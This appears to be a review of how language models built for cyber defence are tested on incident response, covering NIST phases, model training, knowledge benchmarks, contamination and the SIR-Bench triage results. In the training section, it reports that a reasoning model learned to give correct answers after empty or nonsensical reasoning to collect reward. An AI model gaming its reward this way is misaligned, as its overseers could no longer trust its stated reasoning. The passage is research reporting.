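# Evaluating the incident-response competence of language models pretrained for cyber defence

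## Incident response and the language models built for cyber defence

Incident response is the work of confirming, investigating, containing and recovering from a cyberattack. In many organisations it falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and handles security alerts. Much of the job is reading log entries, suspicious emails, reports on known attackers and notes from the previous shift. Language models process text quickly, so security companies and researchers have adapted some of them for this work, usually by training them further on security material. A model with this extra training is called a defence-specialised model.

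It is hard to establish how well a language model built for cyber defence handles incident response. An exam on security terms is easy to write and mark, but a responder's job is mostly judgement about a particular network at a particular time, and a test of that takes far more effort to build. Researchers have used tests ranging from multiple-choice exams to deliberately compromised machines. What each test measures depends on the incident-response work itself and on what people mean by a "cyber" model, a term that covers several quite different things.

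### One incident, from alert to review

The standard American reference on incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It replaced a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle of four phases, at a time when a dedicated team could usually finish the job in a day or two. Incidents now happen often and recovery can take weeks or months, so the new edition treats response as part of an organisation's everyday risk management. It defines an *event* as anything observable on a computer system, such as a login or a software update, and an *incident* as something that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or violates law or security policy.

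In an invented case, an accounts clerk at a manufacturer types a password into a fake login page. That night an attacker signs in with the password, reaches a file server and creates a scheduled task there, which is an instruction to the operating system to run a program at set times. This task restarts the attacker's remote-access program every hour. Two days later the server sends several gigabytes of customer files to an outside storage service.

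The SOC first sees an alert about a sign-in from a country where the clerk has never worked. Alert triage means deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack and how urgently it needs work. At this point the analyst has only the alert, the account's recent sign-in history and perhaps a holiday calendar. A trip abroad would explain the sign-in. Nelson and colleagues call for a preliminary review that confirms the incident and estimates its severity and urgency. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest ranking them by factors such as how critical the affected system is, what data is at stake, how far the attack has progressed and how recoverable the damage is. The analyst phones the clerk, who is at home and has not signed in since the afternoon.

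Investigators use telemetry, the logs and other records that computers, networks and cloud services produce. Sign-in records show where else the account was used, the server's logs show the creation of the task, and network records show the size and destination of the upload. Investigators use these records to work out the order of events, the machines involved in each, and the root cause, which here was a phishing page and an account with no second login factor. They must also decide when to stop looking. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search of machines not yet known to be targets can let the attack continue on them indefinitely. Investigators also record their own actions and preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect, since a prosecution may follow.

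Containment means stopping the attack from spreading. It often starts before the investigation is complete, based on what the investigators know so far about which accounts and machines the attacker controls. The SOC can disable the clerk's account, cut the file server off from the network or block the storage service. Disabling one account causes little disruption, but isolating the server might stop the factory from shipping orders, and the authority to shut down a critical service may sit with senior management. Some organisations deliberately delay containment and redirect the attacker into an isolated environment where staff can watch the attacker's activity. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department before trying this, because the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems.

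During removal, which NIST calls eradication, responders work from the investigators' list of what the attacker touched. They delete the task and the remote-access program, reset the password and turn on a second login factor. They have to decide whether the list is complete enough to act on, because deleting one task achieves very little if the attacker left another on a different machine.

During recovery, responders use the condition of the backups and restored machines as evidence to decide what to restore, in what order, and when it is safe to put it back into use. Restoring a backup from the night after the break-in would also restore the malicious task, so responders check backups for signs of compromise before using them and check the server again before it goes live. A remediation plan sets out, in order, all the steps to remove the attacker's access, repair the damage and fix the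 weakness the attacker used. The plan cannot get the customer files back, and the company may have a legal duty to notify the people they concern.

During review, the organisation uses records of the incident and the response to decide what to change, and produces an after-action report. Nelson and colleagues want responders to share many of the lessons as soon as they find them, before the report is finished, which makes sense because recovery alone can last for months.

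### Three kinds of "cyber" model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) observed in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* that base models often fail to follow instructions reliably, and therefore tested their own with multiple-choice and classification items instead of open-ended questions.

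Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of a task and the desired answers. Fine-tuning on many kinds of requests paired with good replies produces an instruction-tuned model, which can hold a conversation and follow the user's instructions. A reasoning model has had further training to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Cisco offers its security model, Foundation-Sec-8B, in all three versions. *AI-Powered SOC*, a Cisco conference presentation (Maggi and Gioia, 2026), describes them as suited to different needs. The three behave differently enough that a score for one should not be taken as a score for another.

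Foundation-Sec-8B is also the clearest example of continued pretraining, in which an existing model gets further next-word training on a large body of text from one field. Cisco's researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open general model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and trained it further on about five billion tokens of security text. According to Maggi and Gioia, the sources included NIST guides, SOC playbooks and post-mortems of past incidents. Such training mainly supplies vocabulary and facts. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) notes that continued-pretraining collections show what security texts look like, while instruction sets show which security questions a model should answer. A model can be trained on thousands of incident write-ups that contain no command-by-command record of an investigation.

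Other models get the fine-tuning without the extra pretraining. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of the general model DeepSeek-R1 on 68,000 examples that pair information about an incident with a correct answer and the reasoning behind it. In some examples the answer is the next response action, and in others it is how far the response has got, such as whether responders have contained the attack or secured the forensic evidence. This training probably changes what the model does with a log more than what it knows about security. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that examples from past incidents cannot cover newly discovered vulnerabilities, so their system looks up current threat information for each new incident.

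Developers can combine continued pretraining with fine-tuning. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) presents the conversational version of Cisco's model, which went through continued pretraining and then instruction tuning. Describing a security model as "fine-tuned" therefore doesn't tell readers whether it was also trained on a large amount of security text.

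Some security models are versions of general models, and the word "cyber" in their names may have little to do with added knowledge. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security requests and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security evaluation. Its August 2026 successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was also a more permissive version of a general model for vetted defenders, many of whom had been meeting high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, which followed on 5 November, had more specific training. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, describes it as a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6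 Cyber* gives its purpose as finding and validating exploitable weaknesses within limits that the researcher sets. Defenders need that work, but most of it comes before an incident, and it differs from working out what an intruder did.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much security text such a model was trained on. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes the training data as "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, which could include almost any amount of security text. It would be a mistake to group these models with Foundation-Sec-8B because of their names, or to assume that the general versions know less about security.

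Access restrictions also complicate testing. OpenAI gives the example of a defender who asks for a demonstration attack on a published software flaw to check a repair. GPT-5.5 declines by default but writes the attack for users in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. An evaluator without that access would record a failure unrelated to the model's skill. Riley notes that Google and Anthropic also have vetted-access arrangements, so a test report should state the level of access along with the model's name. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 with trusted access, rather than the Cyber version, as the starting point for most defensive work, so a small defence-specialised model competes mainly with large general ones.

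### What an agent harness adds

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a log file. An agent harness is software that lets a model run tools, read their results and continue over many steps. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the sign-in records for the clerk's account. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, perhaps a request to list the scheduled tasks on a file server that appeared in the search results. This continues until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

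Many uses of a language model in a SOC involve much less than this. In one of Maggi and Gioia's demonstrations, an analyst clicks a menu item in Cisco's detection software to send the content of an incident to the model for analysis. The software has already selected the evidence, which an agent would have to find itself.

Test results depend on the choice of tools and on how the harness handles logs too long for the model to take in at once. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a test of incident analysis that uses a deliberately simple harness to assess the models as they are. Commercial products, by contrast, combine models with other components. OpenAI's *Daybreak* presents the company's models, its Codex harness and a set of trusted workflows as parts of one defence system, with action under human control. A good result from such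 a system reflects all its parts, and a further experiment is needed to measure the model's contribution.

### How these tests differ from general evaluations

Very little of the design of a typical general evaluation for language models applies to incident response. Such an evaluation consists of self-contained questions with one right answer each, and the score is the number of correct replies, so all mistakes count equally.

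Hammar and colleagues point out that incident responders often have only partial indicators, such as log files and alerts, and do not know the full scope of the attack. Some of the evidence may also be false, because an attacker who controls a machine can delete or alter its logs. Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring security tools themselves for signs of tampering. Tests can leave this problem out. Jajodia and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the files in SIABench are intact and accessible. This is a fair simplification, but it means the model does not have to check whether each record can be trusted, as a real investigator would.

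A carelessly worded test question can also reveal evidence. For example, "Which address carried out the port scan?" reveals that somebody probed the network for open services. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote such questions to ask first whether there was any sign of a scan. They also contrast incident analysis with capture-the-flag contests, hacking exercises in which a player looks for one hidden string. An investigator must follow several lines of inquiry to find out who was involved, where the incident happened and how it unfolded.

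More than one response can be right. One competent responder might isolate the file server at once, while another blocks the outgoing connection and keeps the server running until the evening. Nelson and colleagues say that every choice of response strategy has trade-offs. This complicates ground truth, the answers or findings that a test treats as correct. Test builders can settle which account the attacker used much more easily than what the company should have done at three in the afternoon, and a marking scheme with a single correct answer will fail some good responders.

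Some errors do more harm than others. If 10 of 1,000 alerts reflect real attacks, a model that dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time but useless. Triage tests therefore need to report at least the detection rate, which is the share of real attacks that the model identifies, and the false-alarm rejection rate, which is the share of harmless alerts that it dismisses. The model in this example scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Delay is also harmful. Hammar and colleagues give the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks files for payment, which may take only a few minutes to encrypt systems or spread across the network.

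Unlike an exam answer, an incident response can itself do damage. Wrongly isolating a server stops real work, and even a correct recovery plan may interrupt the business. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to consider that disruption in deciding when to start recovery. A test that scores a model only on stopping the attacker will favour drastic measures.

Finally, the answer depends on the organisation. NIST dropped detailed how-to instructions from the 2025 edition because practice changes too often, and varies too much between technologies and organisations, for one static document to cover. A hospital and a games studio would treat the same compromised server differently. To measure more than generic advice, a test has to supply context about the organisation, such as a list of important systems and the names of those who may approve a shutdown.

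"Competence" here covers at least four abilities, and dealing with the scheduled task on the file server requires all of them. The model has to *know* that attackers use scheduled tasks to keep their access, a fact recorded in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It has to *find* this task among the many legitimate ones on the server and notice that it appeared minutes after an odd sign-in. It then has to *choose* whether to delete the task now, which may alert the attacker, or wait until the team has checked the other machines. Finally, it has to *carry out* that choice by running the right command on the right machine, with the necessary permission, and confirm afterwards that the task has not come back.

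A model can be good at one of these four abilities and poor at another. Extra training on NIST guides and post-mortems should help with questions drawn from them, but it may not help with a search through unfamiliar logs. A model with patchy recall might still investigate well if its harness lets it look things up. Only experiments can show how closely the four abilities are related, and knowledge takes by far the fewest resources to test.

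## Question-and-answer tests of security knowledge

Developers of defence-specialised models mostly test them with written questions. These usually have one correct answer that a short program can mark, and nobody has to set up logs, tools or machines. Five model families appear repeatedly in this work: Foundation-Sec-8B from Cisco, Primus from the security company Trend Micro, CyberPal 2.0 from IBM, RedSage from three universities, and MiST from the company Dream. Much of their training text comes from the same public catalogues and guides as the test questions, so it helps to know how they were trained before looking at their scores.

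### Five ways to train a security model

Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco gathered the text for Foundation-Sec-8B with a web crawler that followed links outwards from security sites. They reduced 4 tebibytes of raw pages to 25 gibibytes of clean text, or 5.1 billion tokens. They used a small classifier to remove pages unrelated to security, and repeated good material on attackers' techniques so that it appeared more often in training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same model's corpus at 8 billion tokens in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, so the true size is a little uncertain.

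Cisco's team made the conversational version by fine-tuning this base model on example replies and then using preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies people prefer. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* gives two reasons for not adding new security facts at this stage. Earlier research had linked adding them then to more invented answers, and large amounts of security data made it harder to compare candidate models with knowledge tests.

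The reasoning version also starts from the base model. Yang's team fine-tuned it on about two million synthetic examples with the reasoning written out, over a quarter of them about security. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote five responses to each prompt and a program rewarded the ones with a correct final answer. The model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, which earned the same reward, so the team added a penalty to stop it. Most knowledge tests would not detect this behaviour, because they also score only the final answer.

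Primus builds on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its pretraining text comes from ATT&CK, Wikipedia, security vendors and threat reports, and published counts range from just under 2 billion to 2.75 billion tokens. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) count only 835 examples for fine-tuning Primus. Trend Micro's researchers also used questions from one of the main tests in this field to make Primus-Reasoning, a set of worked solutions.

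RedSage starts from Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer open model. Suryanto's team filtered a huge web archive for security pages, mixed in general educational text so that the model would not forget other subjects, and trained on 11.7 billion tokens of the result. They then trained on about 850 million tokens from chosen sources, including ATT&CK, NIST publications, hacking tutorials and software manuals. They used another language model to turn part of this material into 266,000 conversations. They fine-tuned RedSage on these conversations and general examples, then finished with preference training.

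IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models were fine-tuned without continued pretraining. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four general models with 4 to 20 billion parameters: three from the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They built their training data from an earlier set of 403,000 security examples with rather short answers. Experts worked with a language model to set out the reasoning steps for each of 105 kinds of task, and the model then rewrote the answers to follow those steps, using evidence from documents or web searches. Some examples explain how a detection rule finds an attack in a log, which is closer to SOC work than most of the training text used for the other model families.

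Dream's researchers built *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) from only 65 million tokens of vetted documents, whereas Cisco gathered its text with a crawler. They had a language model rewrite the documents as textbook chapters, paraphrases, short questions and answers, and explanations. With a little general data added, this gave 976 million tokens for a stage they call mid-training. The smaller MiST model starts from Qwen3-8B-Base and the larger from a post-trained version of Qwen3-32B. The team then fine-tuned both on 1.55 billion tokens, more than three quarters of them general, and finished with preference training. When the team trained the 8B model on 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text instead, it scored lower on nearly every test, which suggests that rewriting a small, good collection worked better than adding more text.

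### What the tests ask

CTIBench is the test these developers use most. It covers cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit. Its largest part has 2,500 multiple-choice questions on sources such as ATT&CK, NIST guides and European data-protection law.

An example prompt from Kassianik and colleagues asks which of four terms is not a classic security property: confidentiality, availability, correctness or integrity. The answer is correctness. A responder ought to know this, but the question does not concern any stage of an incident. A question about ATT&CK can come closer to incident work if, for example, it describes an intruder who makes a program restart every hour and offers "scheduled task" as one of four techniques. Recognising the technique helps an investigator interpret a finding, but here the question supplies the finding.

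Three other tests use much the same format:

- **CyberMetric** has questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from standards, research papers and books. Experts spent more than 200 hours checking them. Kassianik and colleagues used the 500-question version because the larger ones lack the additional human checking.
- **SecBench** takes many of its questions from a question-writing contest for security experts. The English multiple-choice part has about 600.
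- **SecEval** has more than 2,000 questions in nine areas of security, which GPT-4 wrote from textbooks and official documentation.

SECURE focuses on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. Developers usually use three parts of it: multiple-choice questions about ATT&CK, similar questions about types of software weakness, and true-or-false statements about particular vulnerabilities.

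CTIBench also has a matching task. The model reads an entry from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of individual software flaws, and names the matching category in Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. One entry in Kassianik and colleagues' example prompt says that a web application called Novel-Plus is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through an input field. The correct answer is CWE-89, the category for SQL injection. The entry already names the type of flaw, so the model only has to recall the number.

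Another entry, which mentions a stack overflow in a Tenda router, is harder to classify because CWE has a category for stack overflows and a broader one for any write outside the intended memory. An analyst could defend either, but the test accepts only one answer per entry.

CTIBench calls this "root cause mapping", which is confusing because a flaw's root cause is different from an incident's. The accounts clerk's incident began with a fake login page, and there may have been no CVE entry to look up. The matching task mainly resembles the work of teams that track and repair flaws before an attack. It could help during removal if responders already knew which flaw the attacker had used.

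The severity task comes a little closer to triage. Given a description of a flaw, the model fills in eight fields, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether a user has to do something first. A program turns these into a severity score from 0 to 10. Cisco's researchers then calculate

score = 1 − (average error ÷ 10)

so a model that is always two points out still gets 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 0.815, which sounds good but means an average error of almost two points on a ten-point scale. The task also uses only properties of the flaw itself. It leaves out the organisation's circumstances, which Nelson and colleagues want responders to consider when they rank incidents.

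In CTIBench's technique-extraction task, the model reads a description of an attacker's behaviour and lists the matching ATT&CK techniques. Investigators also do this once they have found the behaviour. The version that Yang and colleagues used has only 60 items.

Suryanto and colleagues made the newest of these tests, RedSage-Bench, themselves. Language models wrote its 30,000 multiple-choice questions from documents the team had collected, then checked and graded the questions. The documents include the manual for arp-scan, a program that lists the machines on a local network, so one question might be which option makes it scan the whole network (`--localnet`). A third of the questions cover general knowledge and frameworks, a third cover tools, and a third cover "skills", which in this test means only offensive skills. Language models also wrote 240 open-ended questions, which people checked.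 A language model, called a model judge, marks each reply to these by comparing it with a reference answer.

### The scores

The table below compares each cyber-defence model with a general model of the same family and size on CTIBench's multiple-choice and matching tasks. The figures are percentages, and ± marks one standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Model | Multiple choice | General model | Matching flaws to categories | General model | Runs |
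|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B, base | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 62.3 ± 1.2 | 72.0 ± 1.7 | 63.0 ± 2.4 | 10 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, instruct | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.5 | 55.8 ± 0.7 | 10 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, reasoning | 69.1 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.4 | 75.3 ± 0.8 | 53.1 ± 0.3 | 5 |
| Primus-merged (Cisco's test) | 64.3 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 0.4 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 55.8 ± 0.7 | 10 |
| RedSage-8B, base | 71.0 | 68.8 | 78.4 | 63.5 | no spread given |
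| RedSage-8B, final | 70.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 54.0 | no spread given |
| MiST-8B, final | 79.3 | 58.2 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 5 |
| MiST-32B, final | 82.7 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 5 |

IBM reports its main results as rankings. On the matching task, Levi and colleagues ranked their 20-billion-parameter CyberPal model first and their 4-billion-parameter model second, ahead of OpenAI's o1 and Google's closed security model, Sec-Gemini v1. On the multiple-choice questions, only Sec-Gemini did better than CyberPal. Ovadia and colleagues later tested the larger CyberPal model, which scored 73.8% on multiple choice and 72.8% on matching. They had turned off the separate reasoning mode in every model that has one, which may have lowered CyberPal's scores.

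Every model in the table beats its general counterpart on both tasks, and most of the gains on matching are far larger than the spread between runs. The gains do not always extend to other tests. The instruct version of Foundation-Sec-8B scored below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CyberMetric (83.0% against 84.7%), SecBench (68.5% against 72.3%), SecEval and the severity task. Cisco's training seems to have improved the model's knowledge of threats and software flaws but weakened it in other areas.

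The choice of starting model can matter more than the security training. Suryanto and colleagues averaged nine test scores for several base models. Foundation-Sec-8B, which was trained for security, scored 76.9%. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.8% with no security training beyond whatever was in its general data. RedSage, which adds security training to that Qwen model, scored 84.6%.

Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. Repeated runs show how much a score varies because of chance in the model's output, but not how much it depends on the choice of questions. For a score of 72% on 600 questions, the uncertainty from that choice is about √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 600), or 1.8 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of this uncertainty, but the base version of Foundation-Sec-8B trails Llama by only 1.2 points on SecBench, which could easily be noise. Its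 nine-point lead on matching is much harder to explain as noise.

Test set-up can greatly affect a model's score. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 85.5% on SecEval in Cisco's tests and 35.4% in Suryanto and colleagues' tests. Part of the gap may come from different versions of the test. Cisco's researchers describe a set of about 1,200 English questions and ask for one letter as the answer, while Ovadia and colleagues list 2,189 questions that can have several correct letters. Kassianik and colleagues had dropped SecEval because it was so easy that it did not separate good models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% and GPT-4 scored 90%. In Ovadia and colleagues' version, scores range from 49% to 76%, so it separates the models quite well.

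A model can also lose marks for putting its answer in the wrong place. DeepHat, another security model, scored 66.4% on the matching task in one Cisco report and 43.4% in the next. Yang and colleagues explain that they required the answer on the last line and DeepHat often put it elsewhere, though an analyst reading the reply would probably have found it.

### Questions from the same books

ATT&CK is in the training material of all five families and is also a source of questions for CTIBench, SECURE and RedSage-Bench. NIST documents appear in both training material and tests too. RedSage's developers trained their model on 1,015 NIST publications and MiST's trained theirs on nearly 17,000 NIST text samples, while CTIBench and CyberMetric both draw questions from NIST material. Foundation-Sec-8B's training text included response playbooks, but the developers' descriptions of these tests don't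 mention playbooks as a source of questions, so what the model learned from them probably has little effect on its scores.

Training a model on security material before testing it is fair, but training it on the test questions is a problem, which researchers call contamination. The Primus-Reasoning training set is the clearest case. Cisco's team searched it for CTIBench items and found exact matches for 83% of the matching task, 83% of the severity task and 33% of the multiple-choice questions. Primus's developers had already reported building the set from CTIBench tasks, and Levi and colleagues also describe Primus as distilling its reasoning from CTIBench. A model trained on those examples has already seen most of two CTIBench tasks, so its CTIBench scores should not be compared with those of CyberPal 2.0 or any other model.

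Other overlaps are harder to judge. RedSage's training text includes 194,134 records from the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity and CWE category to CVE entries. The CWE category is the answer required in the matching task. RedSage's score on that task rose from 67.6% to 78.4% during the stage in which the team added these records and its other chosen documents. The model may have learned to classify flaws or remembered some of the answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

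Ovadia and colleagues took more care to keep test items out of their training data. They removed the CVE entries that appear in CTIBench's matching and severity tasks before generating any training text. They also avoided multiple-choice formats in their synthetic data and deleted every training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. The whole process removed about 3.8% of the examples. MiST-8B still beat Qwen3-8B by 20 points on the matching task, so memorised test entries are unlikely to explain most of that gain. They acknowledge that paraphrased test items could have remained.

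Yang and colleagues have the best evidence that the improvement is real. They built a second matching test from 3,000 newer vulnerabilities, mostly from 2025, to see how models handled unfamiliar entries. The reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B scored 75.3% on the CTIBench task and 70.4% on the new one, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 53.1% to 47.3%. The gap between them therefore changed little, from 22.2 to 23.1 points. However, the Cisco model's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.3, which is effectively a tie.

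RedSage-Bench favours its developers' own model, RedSage, because the questions come from documents in that model's pretraining data. Suryanto and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that closely resembled test questions, but left the documents in the pretraining data. The advantage looks modest, since RedSage's base model beat Qwen3-8B-Base by 0.8 points overall and by 3 points on security frameworks such as ATT&CK.

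### From recall to response

The developers have good practical reasons to use these tests. The tests work even on base models, which only have to continue a pattern. Kassianik and colleagues showed each base model five solved questions followed by a new one, and a program extracted the model's answer. They could repeat this ten times with different examples for very little money. Repeating a test in a cyber range, a controlled set of machines for staging attacks, would mean resetting the machines and running the incident again each time.

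Question-and-answer tests are also cheap enough for controlled experiments that would be very expensive with staged attacks. Ovadia and colleagues trained a version of MiST-8B without the mid-training stage and ran it through the same 13 tasks. It averaged 57.6%, against 62.4% with mid-training and 48.6% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Much of the improvement over Qwen therefore came without mid-training.

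Question-and-answer tests can be criticised for measuring recall rather than incident response. Each question supplies all the evidence and nothing irrelevant, the situation doesn't change while the model works, and a wrong answer does no damage. Cisco's researchers sorted the questions in common security tests by topic and found that application security dominates, while security operations gets little coverage. They acknowledge that such tests leave open whether a model is suitable for wider use. Ovadia and colleagues go further and warn against treating their results as a direct measure of readiness for live security work.

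Even within written tests, a model can score well on questions about threats and badly on choosing what to do about them. Ovadia and colleagues also used AthenaBench, a newer set of threat-intelligence tasks. MiST-8B answered 86.0% of its knowledge questions correctly but only 25.7% of the items that ask for suitable measures to reduce a risk. GPT-5.4-mini, a general model from OpenAI, scored 85.2% and 29.2%. Strict marking may explain some of the low scores, since more than one measure can be sensible. They still matter, because choosing measures is much closer to writing a remediation plan than answering knowledge questions is.

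The published evaluations of Foundation-Sec-8B, RedSage and MiST do not include a multi-step incident test, in which the model must gather evidence, decide what happened and choose a response. Ovadia and colleagues say they did not comprehensively test log analysis, incident triage, tool use or long agentic tasks, among other things. IBM's team presents CyberPal 2.0 as a model for the whole cycle of detection, investigation and response, but the main evidence is its results on CTIBench. Kassianik and colleagues describe pilots in which Foundation-Sec-8B summarises alerts and drafts incident timelines. They say this shortens triage but do not report how much time it saves. Hammar and colleagues built their response planner for multi-step work, but it comes from a different model family.

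Yang and colleagues suggest that their reasoning model suits incident investigation, partly because it did well on general questions that require facts from several documents. Their closest security test is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions that require multi-step reasoning about threats. The reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B scored 41.1% ± 1.7, compared with 33.5% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 50.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 64.3% for GPT-5. It had beaten all three on single-step matching.

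## Tests of alert triage

In a triage test, a model receives an alert and must decide whether it reflects a real attack or is a false alarm. The verdict is easy to mark, but the model may have to search logs to reach it, so these tests are closer to SOC work than exam questions are. The most elaborate, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, presents 794 staged incidents and scores an agent on both its verdicts and the evidence it finds.

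### How SIR-Bench stages an incident

AWS's researchers started from 129 incident patterns in the company's security response records, with customer details removed. Their software, Once Upon A Threat, replays each pattern in a controlled cloud environment. It sets up ordinary servers, storage, accounts and permissions, then carries out the attack from a machine in a separate account. In a stolen-credentials case, it might use a leaked access key to take on a role in another account, list the stored files and copy them to an outside address. The steps keep their original order but happen faster. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records them as they happen, so the agent receives real telemetry even though the attack is staged.

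The team expanded 129 patterns into 794 cases by having a language model write variations with different resource names, regions, times and techniques. Security engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15%. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The false alarms come from legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as storage that a company made public on purpose or a business partner's access from another account.

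Five engineers with three to eight years of incident-response experience wrote the ground truth. For each case, one engineer recorded the correct verdict and the findings that a thorough investigation should produce, and a second engineer reviewed them. The two engineers agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, and their lists of findings beyond the alert overlapped by 81.3% on average.

SIR-Bench measures the accuracy of the verdicts, the number of new findings, and the share of expected tools that the agent used. The agent used every expected tool in every category of attack, so the third measure was no help in judging its skill, and Begimher and colleagues treat that measure as optional for leading models.

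### Detection, false alarms and a combined score

Averaged over ten runs, the agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (a detection rate of 97.1%) and flagged 85 of the 319 false alarms as attacks (a false-alarm rejection rate of 73.4%).

AWS tested only its own agent, which ran on a leading model that the researchers don't name, so the results can't be used to rank models. AWS also sells an investigation agent that draws on the same data sources, but the researchers don't say whether it is the one they tested. They put experienced analysts' detection rate at 85–90% and their rejection rate at 70–80%. Those figures come from SOC operations, where analysts are short of time and information. The analysts didn't work on the same 794 cases, so it is too early to say that the agent beats them.

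The researchers combine the two rates in an F-beta score:

F = (1 + b²)PR ÷ (b²P + R)

Here R is the detection rate, P is the false-alarm rejection rate, and b sets how much more R matters than P. They chose b = 3 for two reasons. A missed attack leaves the intruder in place, whereas a false alarm only wastes time. They also think that a wrong dismissal is more likely to come from shallow reasoning, and a false alarm from caution. The agent's score is

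10 × 0.734 × 0.971 ÷ (9 × 0.734 + 0.971) = 7.13 ÷ 7.58 ≈ 0.94

which agrees with the reported 0.942. However, the formula in the paper has P and R the wrong way round in the denominator. It would give 7.13 ÷ 9.47, or about 0.75, and would reward the rejection of false alarms instead. This looks like a misprint, since the reported score matches the weighting that the researchers describe.

False alarms lower the score very little. An agent that caught every attack but rejected only 40% of the harmless alerts would score 0.87, just above the 0.86 that Begimher and colleagues calculate for human analysts. Few SOCs would want that agent, so it is better to read the two rates separately.

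The researchers also break the results down by type of attack. The last row of this table is a check that weights each category by its number of cases.

| Category | Attacks | Detected | False alarms | Rejected | New findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 135 | 99.3% | 59 | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 186 | 97.3% | 112 | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 100 | 94.0% | 75 | 82.7% | 25.2% |
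| Malicious file execution | 54 | 96.3% | 73 | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| Overall, as reported | 475 | 97.1% | 319 | 73.4% | 41.9% |
| Overall, from the categories | 475 | 97.1% | 319 | 68.6% | 33.9% |

The detection rates are consistent, but the rejection rates by category imply that about 100 false alarms were raised as attacks, while the overall figure gives 85. Averaging over ten runs cannot explain the difference, because the category averages would still have to combine to give the overall figure. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, and the true rejection rate may be below the range given for human analysts.

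The result on malicious files is weak because CloudTrail records requests to AWS services but not which programs run inside a server. An agent with only this log cannot see most of what a malicious file does, however capable its model is.

### The same rates in a working SOC

Attacks make up 60% of SIR-Bench's cases. At that proportion, the agent correctly identifies 461 attacks and wrongly flags 85 harmless alerts, so about 84% of its 546 "attack" verdicts are correct.

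Suppose instead that 10 alerts in 1,000 reflect real attacks. At the same rates, the agent flags 0.971 × 10 ≈ 10 real attacks and 0.266 × 990 ≈ 263 harmless alerts. Its error rates haven't changed, but under 4% of its "attack" verdicts are now correct because harmless alerts far outnumber real attacks.

This is the base-rate problem, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analysed for the systems that raise alerts. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that staff would soon learn to ignore such a system.

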